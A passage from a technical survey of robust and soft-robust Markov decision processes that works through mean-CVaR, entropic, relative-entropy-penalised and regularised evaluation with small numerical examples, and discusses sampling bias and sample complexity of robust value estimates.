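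The earlier two-state example, where the return is p(1 − p) and p is 0.2 or 0.8, shows both effects. Both models return 0.16, so the exact mean-CVaR value is 0.16 for any λ and α. With λ = α = 0.5, the averaged p lies between 0.35 and 0.65. Using the same p in both states gives a return of at least 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23. If the adversary can choose p separately in each state, it makes both transitions as unfavourable as possible and lowers the value to 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12.

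| Example | Exact mean-CVaR value | Average inside the model | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 3.86 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Leak | −7.95 | −4.71 | −4.71 |
| Two linked states | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Lobo and colleagues prove that the rectangular value is thus a lower bound on the value with the average inside the model. It is not a lower bound on the mean-CVaR value, so an owner who treated −4.71 as a cautious estimate for the leak would be badly mistaken.

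The rectangular set has a robust Bellman equation. For a guess V of the next-state values, let

xᵢ = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ pᵢ(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

be the one-step value of state s in model i. The equation sets V(s) to the minimum of Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ over the reweighting set. By the identity above, this minimum is the mean-CVaR value of the numbers xᵢ. One can write it as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear:

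maximise (1 − λ) Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + λ [ b − Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / (1 − α) ]
subject to yᵢ ≥ b − xᵢ and yᵢ ≥ 0 for every model i.

The variable yᵢ is the amount by which model i falls short of the threshold b. If the policy is fixed, sorting the xᵢ gives the answer faster than solving the program. The program is mainly useful for improving the policy, because it stays linear when the action probabilities also become variables.

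For the machine, the average of the one-step values is 1 + 0.675V, and the average of the worst half is 1 + 0.45V. Weighting the two equally gives V = 1 + 0.5625V, so V is again 2.29. The operator is a robust Bellman operator, so repeated updates converge at the usual rate. Lobo and colleagues used this approximation alongside an exact method in tests that included a pest-control problem.

### What the mean-CVaR value guarantees

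If the posterior is right, the policy's expected return is at least the CVaR with probability at least α, because the CVaR is no higher than the percentile value. For the machine that survived eight steps, the CVaR at α = 0.95 is 2.42, so the owner can be at least 95 per cent confident of an expected return of 2.42 or more.

Mixing in the average weakens this guarantee. That machine's average return is 6.08, so with λ = 0.5 its mean-CVaR value is 4.25, and the probability of an expected return below that is much greater than 5 per cent. In the two-model example, half of the buyers get less than 3.86.

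The reweighting form instead guarantees an average return of at least 3.86 as long as no more than 75 per cent of machines are bad. The mean-CVaR value therefore protects a fleet owner against moderate errors in the weights, but not against a model missing from the list, because a weight of zero stays at zero however large the permitted multiple.

The posterior also depends on the prior. Increasing the number of imaginary survivals in the prior from one to nine, with the same eight observed steps, raises the 95 per cent percentile value from 2.82 to 4.07. Using a finite sample of models adds error, which is largest when α is high. With 100 equally weighted models and α = 0.95, the CVaR is the average of only five returns.

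### Distributionally robust processes

The reweighting set allows for errors in a single list of weights. For a fixed model, the mean-CVaR value is therefore a special case of distributionally robust evaluation, in which only the limits on each ξᵢ restrict the adversary's choice of weights.

In the earlier example of nested confidence regions, the adversary put a weight of 0.1 on p = 0.5 and 0.9 on p = 0.7. If the model is fixed, the worst average return is 0.1 × 1.82 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.61. The reduction to an ordinary robust problem in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* gave 2.58, so the approximation is off by only 0.03 here.

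Yu and Xu also allow disjoint sets. Suppose 60 per cent of machines come from a factory where p lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rest come from one where it lies between 0.9 and 1. The worst distribution sets p to the lower limit for each factory, and the average return for a fixed model is 0.6 × 1.82 + 0.4 × 5.26 = 3.20. The robust value over the whole range is still 1.82, because it doesn't depend on the factories' shares.

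Later work adds a scenario label to each draw of the transition probabilities, so a constraint can apply to only some scenarios. For example, if the label is the factory, one could require that p averages at least 0.6 among machines from the first factory. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) uses such "lifted" sets to combine limits on averages with limits on the statistical distance from a reference distribution. If only the range of possible probabilities is known, the method reduces to ordinary robust evaluation. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) notes that these sets still require the uncertain probabilities of different states to be independent.

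*Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) uses "distributionally robust" in another sense, for processes whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. The uncertain distribution is over next states rather than over models, so this is robust evaluation in the sense used so far.

### Entropic criteria

CVaR draws a sharp line between the worst models and the rest. The entropic risk measure instead gives lower returns gradually more weight. For an uncertain quantity X and a level of risk aversion β > 0, it is

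ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)].

*Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) uses the entropic risk measure to guard against uncertainty about the model. For the machine's two possible returns, the measure is 5.09 at β = 0.1, 3.17 at β = 0.5 and 2.51 at β = 1. It approaches the average return as β falls to 0 and the worst return as β grows.

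A drawback of the entropic score is that it depends on the unit of reward. If the owner counts in cents instead of dollars but keeps β = 0.1, the machine's score falls from 5.09 dollars to 1.89. This dependence also prevents the usual Bellman equation. Discounting and transition probabilities both scale down the value of the next state, but halving a payoff does not halve its entropic score. With β = 0.5, half of the machine's return scores 2.05 dollars, while half of the full return's score is 1.59.

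Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, found a way around this. They apply the entropic measure to the whole random return, so it covers chance within the model as well as uncertainty about the model. They also assume that the model is redrawn at every step. For a fixed policy, the value at step t then satisfies

V_t(s) = ERM_{βγᵗ}[ r(s, a) + γV_{t+1}(s′) ],

where the policy chooses a, and s′ follows the mean model p̄.

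This works because the entropic measure has two properties. First, applying it to the randomness within each model and then across the models gives the same result as applying it to both at once. Second, multiplying a payoff by γ has the same effect as multiplying both the measure's value and the level of risk aversion, β, by γ, so β shrinks by this factor at every step. The agent becomes less cautious over time because discounting makes later gambles smaller. The best policy therefore depends on the time step as well as the state, but it needs no randomness or memory of the past.

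For the machine with β = 0.5, this criterion gives 2.38, while the mean model gives 3.08. A machine known to have p = 0.75 also scores 2.38. The criterion penalizes both chance and ignorance, but it does not distinguish between them when the model is assumed to be redrawn. Hau and colleagues present their results as a basis for studying the harder case of a fixed model.

To avoid the dependence on units, they also use the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which picks the best β for a given confidence level α:

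EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of [ ERM_β(X) + log(1 − α) / β ].

EVaR scales with the unit of reward, and its α has the same meaning as in CVaR. It is never above CVaR at the same level, so it is also a lower bound on the percentile value. EVaR has no Bellman equation of its own, but one can solve the entropic equation for many values of β and keep the best result. Hau and colleagues prove how many values are enough. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and α = 0.99, about 76 are enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best if the entropic problems are solved exactly.

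## Soft-robust evaluation with a penalty on changes to the model

Computing the robust and mean-CVaR values requires a set or list of possible models. An owner may have only a single estimate, such as p = 0.75, and no clear idea which errors in it to treat as possible. In the soft-robust process of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary may choose any transition probabilities at every step, but the process penalizes each departure from the nominal model by adding to the agent's return.

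### The penalised Bellman equation

Let p₀ be the nominal model, and let D(q, p₀) ≥ 0 be the payment when the adversary replaces the nominal next-state probabilities with q. The penalised value V_D is the lowest expected discounted sum of rewards and payments that the adversary can reach. For a policy that depends only on the current state, it satisfies

V_D(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min over q of ( Σₛ′ q(s′) V_D(s′) + D(q, p₀(· | s, a)) ) ].

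The robust Bellman equation is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside an (s, a)-rectangular set and infinite outside it, so the adversary can choose any model in the set but none outside it. If every change to the nominal model has an infinite penalty, the result is the ordinary Bellman equation for that model.

The argument used for the robust equation also shows that the right-hand side is a contraction with factor γ, because the penalties cancel along with the rewards. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the adversary gains nothing by changing the probabilities over time, since one fixed model attains the minimum.

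### Duality with convex risk measures

The minimum in the equation is a score for the gamble over next states:

ρ(V) = min over q of [ Σₛ′ q(s′) V(s′) + D(q, p₀) ].

Raising a next-state value never lowers this score, and adding a constant to all the values adds the same constant to the score. The score of a mixture of two gambles is at least the same mixture of their scores, because the adversary must use a single q against the mixture but could choose a different q against each gamble. A convex risk measure is the negative of a score with these three properties.

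The duality theorem, which Zhang and colleagues take from Föllmer and Schied, states the converse. Every score with these properties comes from some penalty, and one can recover a suitable penalty from the score:

D(q, p₀) = max over V of [ ρ(V) − Σₛ′ q(s′) V(s′) ].

Penalised evaluation is therefore the same as risk-averse evaluation in the nominal model. An owner who is certain that p = 0.75 but dislikes gambles can arrive at the same value as one who is indifferent to gambles but suspects that p is wrong. The penalised score measures risk over next states and cannot separate chance from ignorance of the model, whereas CVaR over models measures that ignorance.

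Zhang and colleagues' score can differ from an older criterion, the Markov risk measure, only when the policy randomises. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions, one that always leads to a state worth 10 and one that always leads to a state worth 0. Zhang and colleagues score each action separately and then average the scores, which gives 5. The Markov risk measure first combines the two actions into one distribution over next states and then scores that distribution. With the entropic score introduced below and β = 1, the result is 0.69.

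### The relative-entropy penalty

Zhang and colleagues study one penalty in detail, the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, divided by a parameter β > 0:

D(q, p₀) = (1/β) Σₛ′ q(s′) log( q(s′) / p₀(s′) ).

A small β makes departures expensive, and a large β makes them cheap. To find the minimum, let Z = Σₛ′ p₀(s′) exp(−βV(s′)) and define

q*(s′) = p₀(s′) exp(−βV(s′)) / Z.

Substituting p₀ = q*Z exp(βV) into the penalty gives, for any q,

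Σₛ′ q(s′) V(s′) + D(q, p₀) = (1/β) Σₛ′ q(s′) log( q(s′) / q*(s′) ) − (1/β) log Z.

The first term on the right is a relative entropy, so it is never negative and equals zero only when q = q*. The minimum is therefore −(1/β) log Z, and the evaluation equation becomes

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − (γ/β) log Σₛ′ p₀(s′ | s, a) exp(−βV(s′)) ].

This replaces a search over all distributions with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary expectation. The worst distribution q* shifts probability towards next states with lower values, by an amount that grows exponentially with the difference in value.

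For the machine with a nominal p of 0.75, the stopped state still has value 0, and the running state satisfies

V = 1 − (0.9/β) log( 0.75 exp(−βV) + 0.25 ).

| β | Penalised value | Survival probability in the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to 0 | 3.08 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.31 |
| Grows without limit | 1 | 0 |

At the top of the table, the penalty is large enough to prevent any change to the model, so the value is that of the nominal model. At the bottom, changes are penalized so little that the machine stops after its first step.

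The log-average is the entropic risk measure from the previous section, but here β stays the same at every step. RASR shrinks β by a factor of γ at each step, which gave the machine a higher value, 2.38 at β = 0.5. With a constant β, the best policy does not depend on the time step.

For small β, the log-average is close to the mean of the next-state value minus β/2 times its variance. With this approximation, the machine's value is 2.86 at β = 0.1, which is correct to two decimals, and 2.02 at β = 1, which is too high by 0.10. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses the soft-robust equation, without its higher-order terms, to interpret the uncertainty penalties in algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset. These algorithms often measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of learned models, and such a variance combines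 randomness in the transitions with uncertainty about their probabilities.

As in the confidence regions, relative entropy excludes any model that allows a transition the nominal model rules out, because it is infinite for such a model. With a nominal p of 1, the penalised value is therefore 10 for every β.

A penalty based on total variation avoids this. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses one in problems where every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few factors. The adversary changes the factors, and the penalty for each state and action is the weighted sum of the penalties for its factors. For the machine with nominal p = 1, a penalty of 2 per unit of probability moved gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Because this penalty is linear, the adversary moves either all of the probability or none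 of it.

### A guarantee that weakens gradually

The penalised value is a minimum over all models, so no particular model p can give a lower sum of return and payments. This yields the guarantee

V_p(s) ≥ V_D(s) − E_p[ Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ D(p, p₀) ],

where the payment at step t is for the state and action reached at that step. In any model, the return is at least the penalised value minus the expected discounted penalty for that model.

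Suppose β = 1 and the true p is 0.5. The relative entropy of this p from 0.75 is 0.144, and the machine runs for an expected 1.82 discounted steps. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.144 × 1.82 = 0.24, so the return is at least 1.92 − 0.24 = 1.68. The actual return is 1.82.

| True p | Actual return | Bound for β = 0.1 | Bound for β = 0.5 | Bound for β = 1 | Robust bound for p from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
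| 0.9 | 5.26 | −0.58 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.82 |
| 0.75 | 3.08 | 2.86 | 2.29 | 1.92 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 1.82 |
| 0.4 | 1.56 | −1.00 | 1.52 | 1.53 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | −3.52 | 1.01 | 1.28 | None |

The robust guarantee is constant inside its uncertainty set and does not apply outside it, while the penalised guarantee falls steadily as the true model moves away from the nominal one. The penalised guarantee is exact for the worst model q*, which is why the bound for β = 0.5 is so close to the actual return at p = 0.5. It also falls when p is better than expected, because relative entropy increases with helpful departures from the nominal model as well as harmful ones.

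To turn the bound into a number, the owner still needs to know how far the true model could be from the nominal one. If the relative entropy is at most δ for every state and action, the expected penalty is at most γδ / (β(1 − γ)). With δ = 0.144 and β = 1, this is 1.29 instead of 0.24, because the formula includes penalties after the machine has stopped. For a fixed policy, one could also compute a separate robust value for each plausible set. The penalised value covers errors of every size in a single calculation, which is most useful when the same calculation also chooses the policy.

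### Choosing β

Zhang and colleagues recommend a β on the same scale as 1 − γ because the error bound for learning from data contains the factor exp(β/(1 − γ))/β, which is smallest at β = 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 27 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 1. They do not know whether the exponential growth is unavoidable in their setting.

This advice makes learning easier but guarantees little protection. At β = 0.1, the machine's penalised value is only 0.22 below its nominal value, and the guarantee for p = 0.5 is 0.50.

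The owner can instead choose β so that the worst model lies at the edge of the confidence region. In the earlier example where machines survived 75 of 100 steps, the region extended down to about p = 0.66. The worst model has this p when β is about 0.15. The penalised value is then 2.75, and the guarantee at the edge of the region is 2.48, the same as the robust value. With 10,000 observations and the same survival rate, the matching β is about 0.015, so a hundred times as much data lowers β by a factor of about 10. As with the entropic score, β must also be rescaled if the unit of reward changes.

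### Policy gradients and their limits

Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy gradient of the penalised value has the usual form,

∇V_D(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

except that the expectation is over runs in the worst model for the current policy. If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves and the agent visits every state, any policy that no small change can improve is also the best policy overall. Huang and colleagues had shown that Markov risk measures can lack this property.

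The resulting convergence guarantee is weak in practice. Let M be an upper limit on 1 divided by the discounted share of time spent in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of at most ε is certain after

16 |A| M⁴ / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

steps, where |A| is the number of actions. With two equally likely starting states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, M can be as high as 20, and the bound is about 5 trillion steps. In Zhang and colleagues' own test with 14 states, the method found the optimal policy in between 67 and 234 steps.

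The theorem's assumption of exact gradients is a more serious limitation. The agent's data come from the nominal model, but the gradient formula averages over the worst-case model. At β = 1, the machine runs for 3.08 expected discounted steps in the nominal model and 1.38 in the worst-case model, so averaging over simulator runs of the nominal model would give the wrong gradient.

The penalty has an advantage over some hard uncertainty sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refutes earlier claims that gradient methods find near-optimal robust policies for general sets. In its counterexample, which has three states and two possible models, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and every small change to that policy raises this cost, although another policy achieves 0.1. The paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard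 for finite sets of models, even though evaluating a policy over such a set is easy.

The gradient method can fail when several models are equally bad for a policy and improving the policy under each would require conflicting changes. With a relative-entropy penalty, each policy has only one worst model, and Kitamura and colleagues prove that this is enough for the method to succeed. They penalize changes to the distribution of every action in a state, whether or not the policy uses that action, so the worst model leaves the distributions of rarely used actions almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues penalize only changes to the distribution of the action taken, so the worst distribution for an action does not depend on how often the policy chooses it.

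Kitamura and colleagues show that a large enough quadratic penalty gives a single worst model in any convex set, even one that isn't rectangular. A large penalty makes the optimisation easier, but it also keeps the worst model close to the nominal one and so gives somewhat less protection.

### Robustness from regularising the policy

Many learning algorithms penalise the policy rather than an adversary. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove that penalising the policy amounts to robust evaluation with uncertain rewards.

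Suppose the rewards for the actions in a state can differ from their nominal values by any vector of Euclidean norm at most α_r. The worst such vector points in the opposite direction to the vector of action probabilities and lowers the expected reward by α_r ‖π(· | s)‖, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. A policy that always takes the same action loses α_r, while one that chooses between two actions with equal probability loses only about 0.71α_r, because the adversary has to spread its changes over both.

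Uncertain transitions need a second penalty that depends on the value function. The "twice-regularised" equation is

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] − ‖π(· | s)‖ ( α_r + γα_p ‖V‖ ),

where α_p limits the length of the change in the transition probabilities. For the machine, let α_r = 0, and let α_p be 0.05 in the running state and 0 in the stopped one. Then V = 1 + 0.675V − 0.045V, so V = 2.70, as if p were 0.70.

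This is slightly too pessimistic. Any fall in the survival probability must raise the stopping probability by the same amount, so a change of length 0.05 can lower p only to about 0.715, which gives 2.80. The equation omits this constraint, so the probabilities can add up to less than 1. Later work by Kumar and colleagues restores the constraint but requires some extra computation.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the 2021 paper, reports that twice-regularised evaluation is much faster than robust evaluation. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating a policy took 0.008 seconds with the ordinary method, 0.02 seconds with the twice-regularised method and 54.8 seconds with a robust method that solved a minimisation problem at every update. The gap would be smaller if the robust method used the fast sorting methods available for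 some uncertainty sets.

The proof of convergence also limits the uncertainty by requiring α_p to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. It places a further condition on the nominal model. With γ = 0.9, the limit on α_p is 0.079 for two states and 0.011 for 100. The two-state limit is too small to cover a machine whose p may be 0.5 instead of 0.75.

These results assume that the adversary sets the rewards in each state separately. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) drops this assumption and considers all reward functions with a given correlation to the nominal one, so changing the reward in one state limits the possible changes in others.

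### Maximum-entropy policies

Soft actor-critic and other maximum-entropy methods reward the agent for acting randomly. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's worst-case return over a certain set of reward functions. The worst reward in the set is r(s, a) − log π(a | s), where the second term, −log π(a | s), is lowest for the actions the policy takes most often.

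But −log π(a | s) is never negative, so this "worst" reward is never below the real one. If two actions each have a reward of 1 and the policy chooses each with probability 1/2, the worst-case reward is 1.69. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same objection, and finds that the set never contains the original reward function and moves further from it as the number of steps grows.

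Measuring randomness relative to a reference policy π₀ solves this problem. The worst reward is then r(s, a) − log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ), and the set contains the original reward. When π₀ is uniform, the random policy scores exactly 1, and a policy that always takes the same action scores 0.31. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the reference-weighted version of the same equivalence.

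In the other direction, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward function whose maximum-entropy policy is optimal in the worst case over that collection. That function is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

The result for changed transition probabilities is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on worst-case performance, and the agent must train on a different, more pessimistic reward. For episodes of T steps, it is

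(1/T) log r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state.

The logarithm requires positive rewards, which excludes the machine because its reward is 0 when it is stopped. Computing the entropy term requires knowing the transition model unless every state is equally noisy. The guaranteed set grows as the policy becomes more random, but it differs from the usual relative-entropy sets. Eysenbach and Levine warn that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those usual sets.

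Their experiments still show a practical benefit. In one simulated task, a robot inserts a peg into a hole, and the experimenters search for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeed almost every time when the displacement is small, but only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeds at 1.5 and 2 centimetres. It has learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always takes the same one. In tests with changed body masses, maximum-entropy learning did at least about as well as two methods designed for robustness when the entropy bonus was large.

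*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) also finds that entropy-regularised policies cope better with noisy observations of chaotic systems. But *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that in control problems that need precise actions, the entropy bonus can steer learning towards policies that fail, even where algorithms without the bonus succeed.

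## Estimating robust and soft-robust values from samples

The evaluations so far sum over all next states using known transition probabilities. An agent often has too many states for such sums, or has only a simulator that produces one next state at a time. It must then estimate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from sampled transitions.

### Temporal-difference targets

Temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate V(s) for each state. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates

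V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ],

where α is a small step size. The sum r + γV(s′) is the target, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. For a machine with p = 0.75, the target is 1 + 0.9V three times in four and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 0.675V, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the errors cancel over many small steps and the estimate settles at 3.08.

Q-learning applies the same idea to action values and assumes that the agent will take the best next action. A deep Q-network, or DQN, stores these values in a neural network. Derman and colleagues give two modified targets for it:

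robust target = r + γ min over p in 𝒫 of Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

soft-robust target = r + γ Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

Because these targets take the maximum over actions, they lead to the value of the best policy. To evaluate a fixed policy π, one replaces the maximum with the average Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′). Actor-critic methods, which learn a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic), also replace the maximum. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor outputs a single action μ(s′), and the target uses Q(s′, μ(s′)) instead.

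### SR-AC and the MPO variants

Derman and colleagues' own algorithm, soft-robust actor-critic (SR-AC), works with the long-run average reward. Its critic represents V(s) as a sum of features of the state, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The agent picks an action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state in the nominal model.
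2. It moves its estimate ĝ of the average reward a little towards r.
3. It computes the error δ = r − ĝ + Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s).
4. It changes the critic's coefficients in proportion to δ times the features of s.
5. It changes the policy's parameters in proportion to δ ∇log π(a | s).

The algorithm computes the error using the mean model rather than the observed next state, which determines where the run continues. The actor's step sizes shrink faster than the critic's, so the critic has time to adapt to each policy.

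Mankowitz and colleagues start from maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and change only the evaluation step. The agent acts in the nominal simulator and stores its transitions. For a stored state, action and reward, each of three simulators produces a next state sᵢ, and the policy supplies an action aᵢ there. The robust target is

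r + γ minᵢ Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ),

and the soft-robust target has the average over i in place of the minimum. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and this target. Q̂ is an older copy of the network, refreshed every 200 updates, which keeps the target from moving with every change to Q. The entropy-regularised versions also subtract a penalty at each sᵢ for departing from the previous policy.

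All the models must therefore produce next states from the same state and action. This is easy with resettable simulators, but a factory can't put three worn robots into exactly the same position, so it would have to query models learned from the robots' data.

The soft-robust target can be estimated from a single next state, because picking model i with probability wᵢ and sampling a next state from it is the same as sampling from the mean model. The agent must pick again at every step. If it keeps one model for a whole run, as domain randomisation does, the models in which it visits a state most often get too much weight in that state's estimate. When several next states are available, the agent must average their values, not the states, because the average of three pole positions is a position that none of the models leads to.

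### The bias of a sampled minimum

One sampled next state per model is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average value across models, but not of the minimum. Suppose two identical models each lead to a value of 0 or 10 with equal chance. Each has an expected value of 5, so the worst case is also 5. But if we draw one next state from each, the smaller value is 10 only when both draws are 10, which happens a quarter of the time, so the sampled minimum averages 2.5. Adding a third identical model lowers this average to 1.25, even though it does not change the uncertainty.

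More training does not remove this error, because the target is wrong on average. If the machine's possible survival probabilities are 0.5 and 0.75, two independent draws, one from each, both show survival with probability 0.375. The learned value is 1/(1 − 0.3375) = 1.51 instead of 1.82. The original pair, 0.5 and 1, causes no bias, because the good machine always survives and its draw is never the lower one.

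The agent can reduce the bias by averaging several draws from each model before taking the minimum. In the example with values of 0 and 10, averaging 100 draws per model raises the expected minimum to about 4.7.

In a deterministic simulator, each model has only one possible next state for a given state and action, so a single draw equals the expectation and the minimum over models is exact. The physics simulations that Mankowitz and colleagues use have deterministic transitions, but their target also draws the next action from a random policy, separately for each model. If the policy chooses with equal chance between actions worth 0 and 10, the minimum over two identical simulators again averages 2.5. The bias disappears only if the agent averages over actions before taking the minimum, or as the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

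With sets defined by a distance from the nominal model, by contrast, the agent samples only the nominal model and must infer how much an adversary could lower the value. This is easy for the contamination model, because the minimum expected value over the set is linear in the nominal probabilities. The estimate (1 − δ)V(s′) + δ min V is therefore unbiased with one sampled next state s′.

Total-variation sets do not have this property. Suppose the nominal survival probability p is 0.75 and the adversary can move up to 0.25 of the probability, so the exact minimum is 0.5V. With one sample, the estimated minimum is 0.75V if survival is observed and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.75 × 0.75V = 0.5625V, which leads to a value of 2.03, above the true robust value of 1.82. Overestimating is worse than being too pessimistic, because the estimate is no longer a lower bound.

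With relative-entropy or chi-square uncertainty sets, a robust target estimated from a single sampled next state equals the ordinary target. These sets allow only next states that have positive probability under the reference distribution. When that distribution is built from one sample, the adversary can choose only the observed state.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo and other remedies

Taking more samples per update reduces the bias but never removes it entirely. In the total-variation example, the exact value is 0.5V, and the average estimate is 0.5625V with one sample, 0.516V with two and 0.501V with four. Each doubling of the sample size changes the average estimate, first by −0.047V, then by −0.015V and so on, and adding all these changes to the one-sample average gives the exact value.

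Multilevel Monte Carlo picks one of these corrections at random by drawing a level N. It collects 2ᴺ⁺¹ next states, computes the minimum from all of them, and subtracts the average of the minima computed from each half. It then divides the difference by the probability of drawing N, to make up for the levels it skipped, and adds the result to a one-sample estimate. On average, the added term equals the sum of all the corrections, so the estimate is unbiased.

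The difficulty is the cost. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier robust methods chose high levels so often that the expected number of samples per estimate was infinite. Making high levels rarer lowers the cost but divides their corrections by smaller probabilities, which raises the variance. Xu and colleagues halve the probability from each level to the next and cap the level at N_max. The expected number of samples is then N_max + 2. For total variation, the remaining bias is at most

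6 (1 + 1/δ) 2^(−N_max/2) × (highest value − lowest value).

With δ = 0.25 and N_max = 20, an estimate needs 22 samples on average, though about one estimate in a million needs two million. The bias is at most 3 per cent of the range of values, and the bound on the variance grows only in proportion to N_max.

For some sets, one can instead rewrite the minimum so that a single sample suffices. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, do this for chi-square sets of radius δ, where the minimum equals

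max over η of [ η − √(1 + δ) √M(η) ], with M(η) = E[ max(η − V(s′), 0)² ].

One next state gives an unbiased estimate of M(η) but not of its square root. They replace the root using the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of [ z/(2u) + u/2 ].

For a fixed u, M(η) now enters linearly, and the agent learns η and u alongside the values. Dividing by a very small u would make the updates unstable, so the algorithm keeps u at or above a lower limit ℓ. This changes the result by at most √(1 + δ) ℓ/2.

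The relative-entropy penalty has a logarithm in place of the square root. In their robust fitted-Z iteration, Zhang and colleagues learn the quantity inside the logarithm,

Z(s, a) = E[ exp(−β maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)) ],

which one next state estimates without bias. They start with Z = 1 everywhere, and each round fits a new Z by least squares to the sampled exponentials. The action value then follows as Q = r − (γ/β) log Z. For a fixed policy, the policy's average of Q again replaces the maximum.

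However, the logarithm magnifies errors in Z when Z is small. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, a state with value 10 has exp(−βV) = 0.000045, so an error of 0.0001 in Z, negligible for larger Z, is larger than Z itself.

### How many samples are enough

For ordinary decision processes, Zurek and Chen (2026) show in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that estimating the transition model from data and planning in it finds a good policy with the fewest possible samples, up to a constant factor. Evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one, but most robust results also concern finding the best policy. The table gives upper bounds on the number of samples for S states, A actions and an error of ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

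| Task | Source | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, ordinary, discounted | Zurek and Chen | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Best policy, ordinary, average reward | Zurek and Chen | SAH / ε² |
| Evaluation, robust, average reward | Xu and colleagues | SAt² / ((1 − κ)²ε²) |
| Best policy, chi-square set, data from one run | Mandal and colleagues | 1 / ε⁶, other factors omitted |

Here H limits how much the starting state can matter under the best policy, and κ is the factor by which each robust update shrinks differences. The mixing time t measures how long the starting state continues to noticeably affect the process. Xu and colleagues do not claim that their dependence on S, A or κ is the best possible.

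*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for discounted robust evaluation that also needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The adversary mixes a finite list of models and can choose different weights at each state, and the agent can sample from each model. No method can improve on 1/ε² in general, because if the models are all identical, the problem becomes ordinary evaluation, which already needs on the order of 1/ε² samples.

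So robustness need not change how the number of samples grows with accuracy. With or without it, halving the error takes four times as many samples. Halving the error multiplies the bound of Mandal and colleagues by 64, but their agent has a harder task because it learns from a single run that it can't reset and approximates the value function. They prove that this many samples are enough, but fewer might be too.

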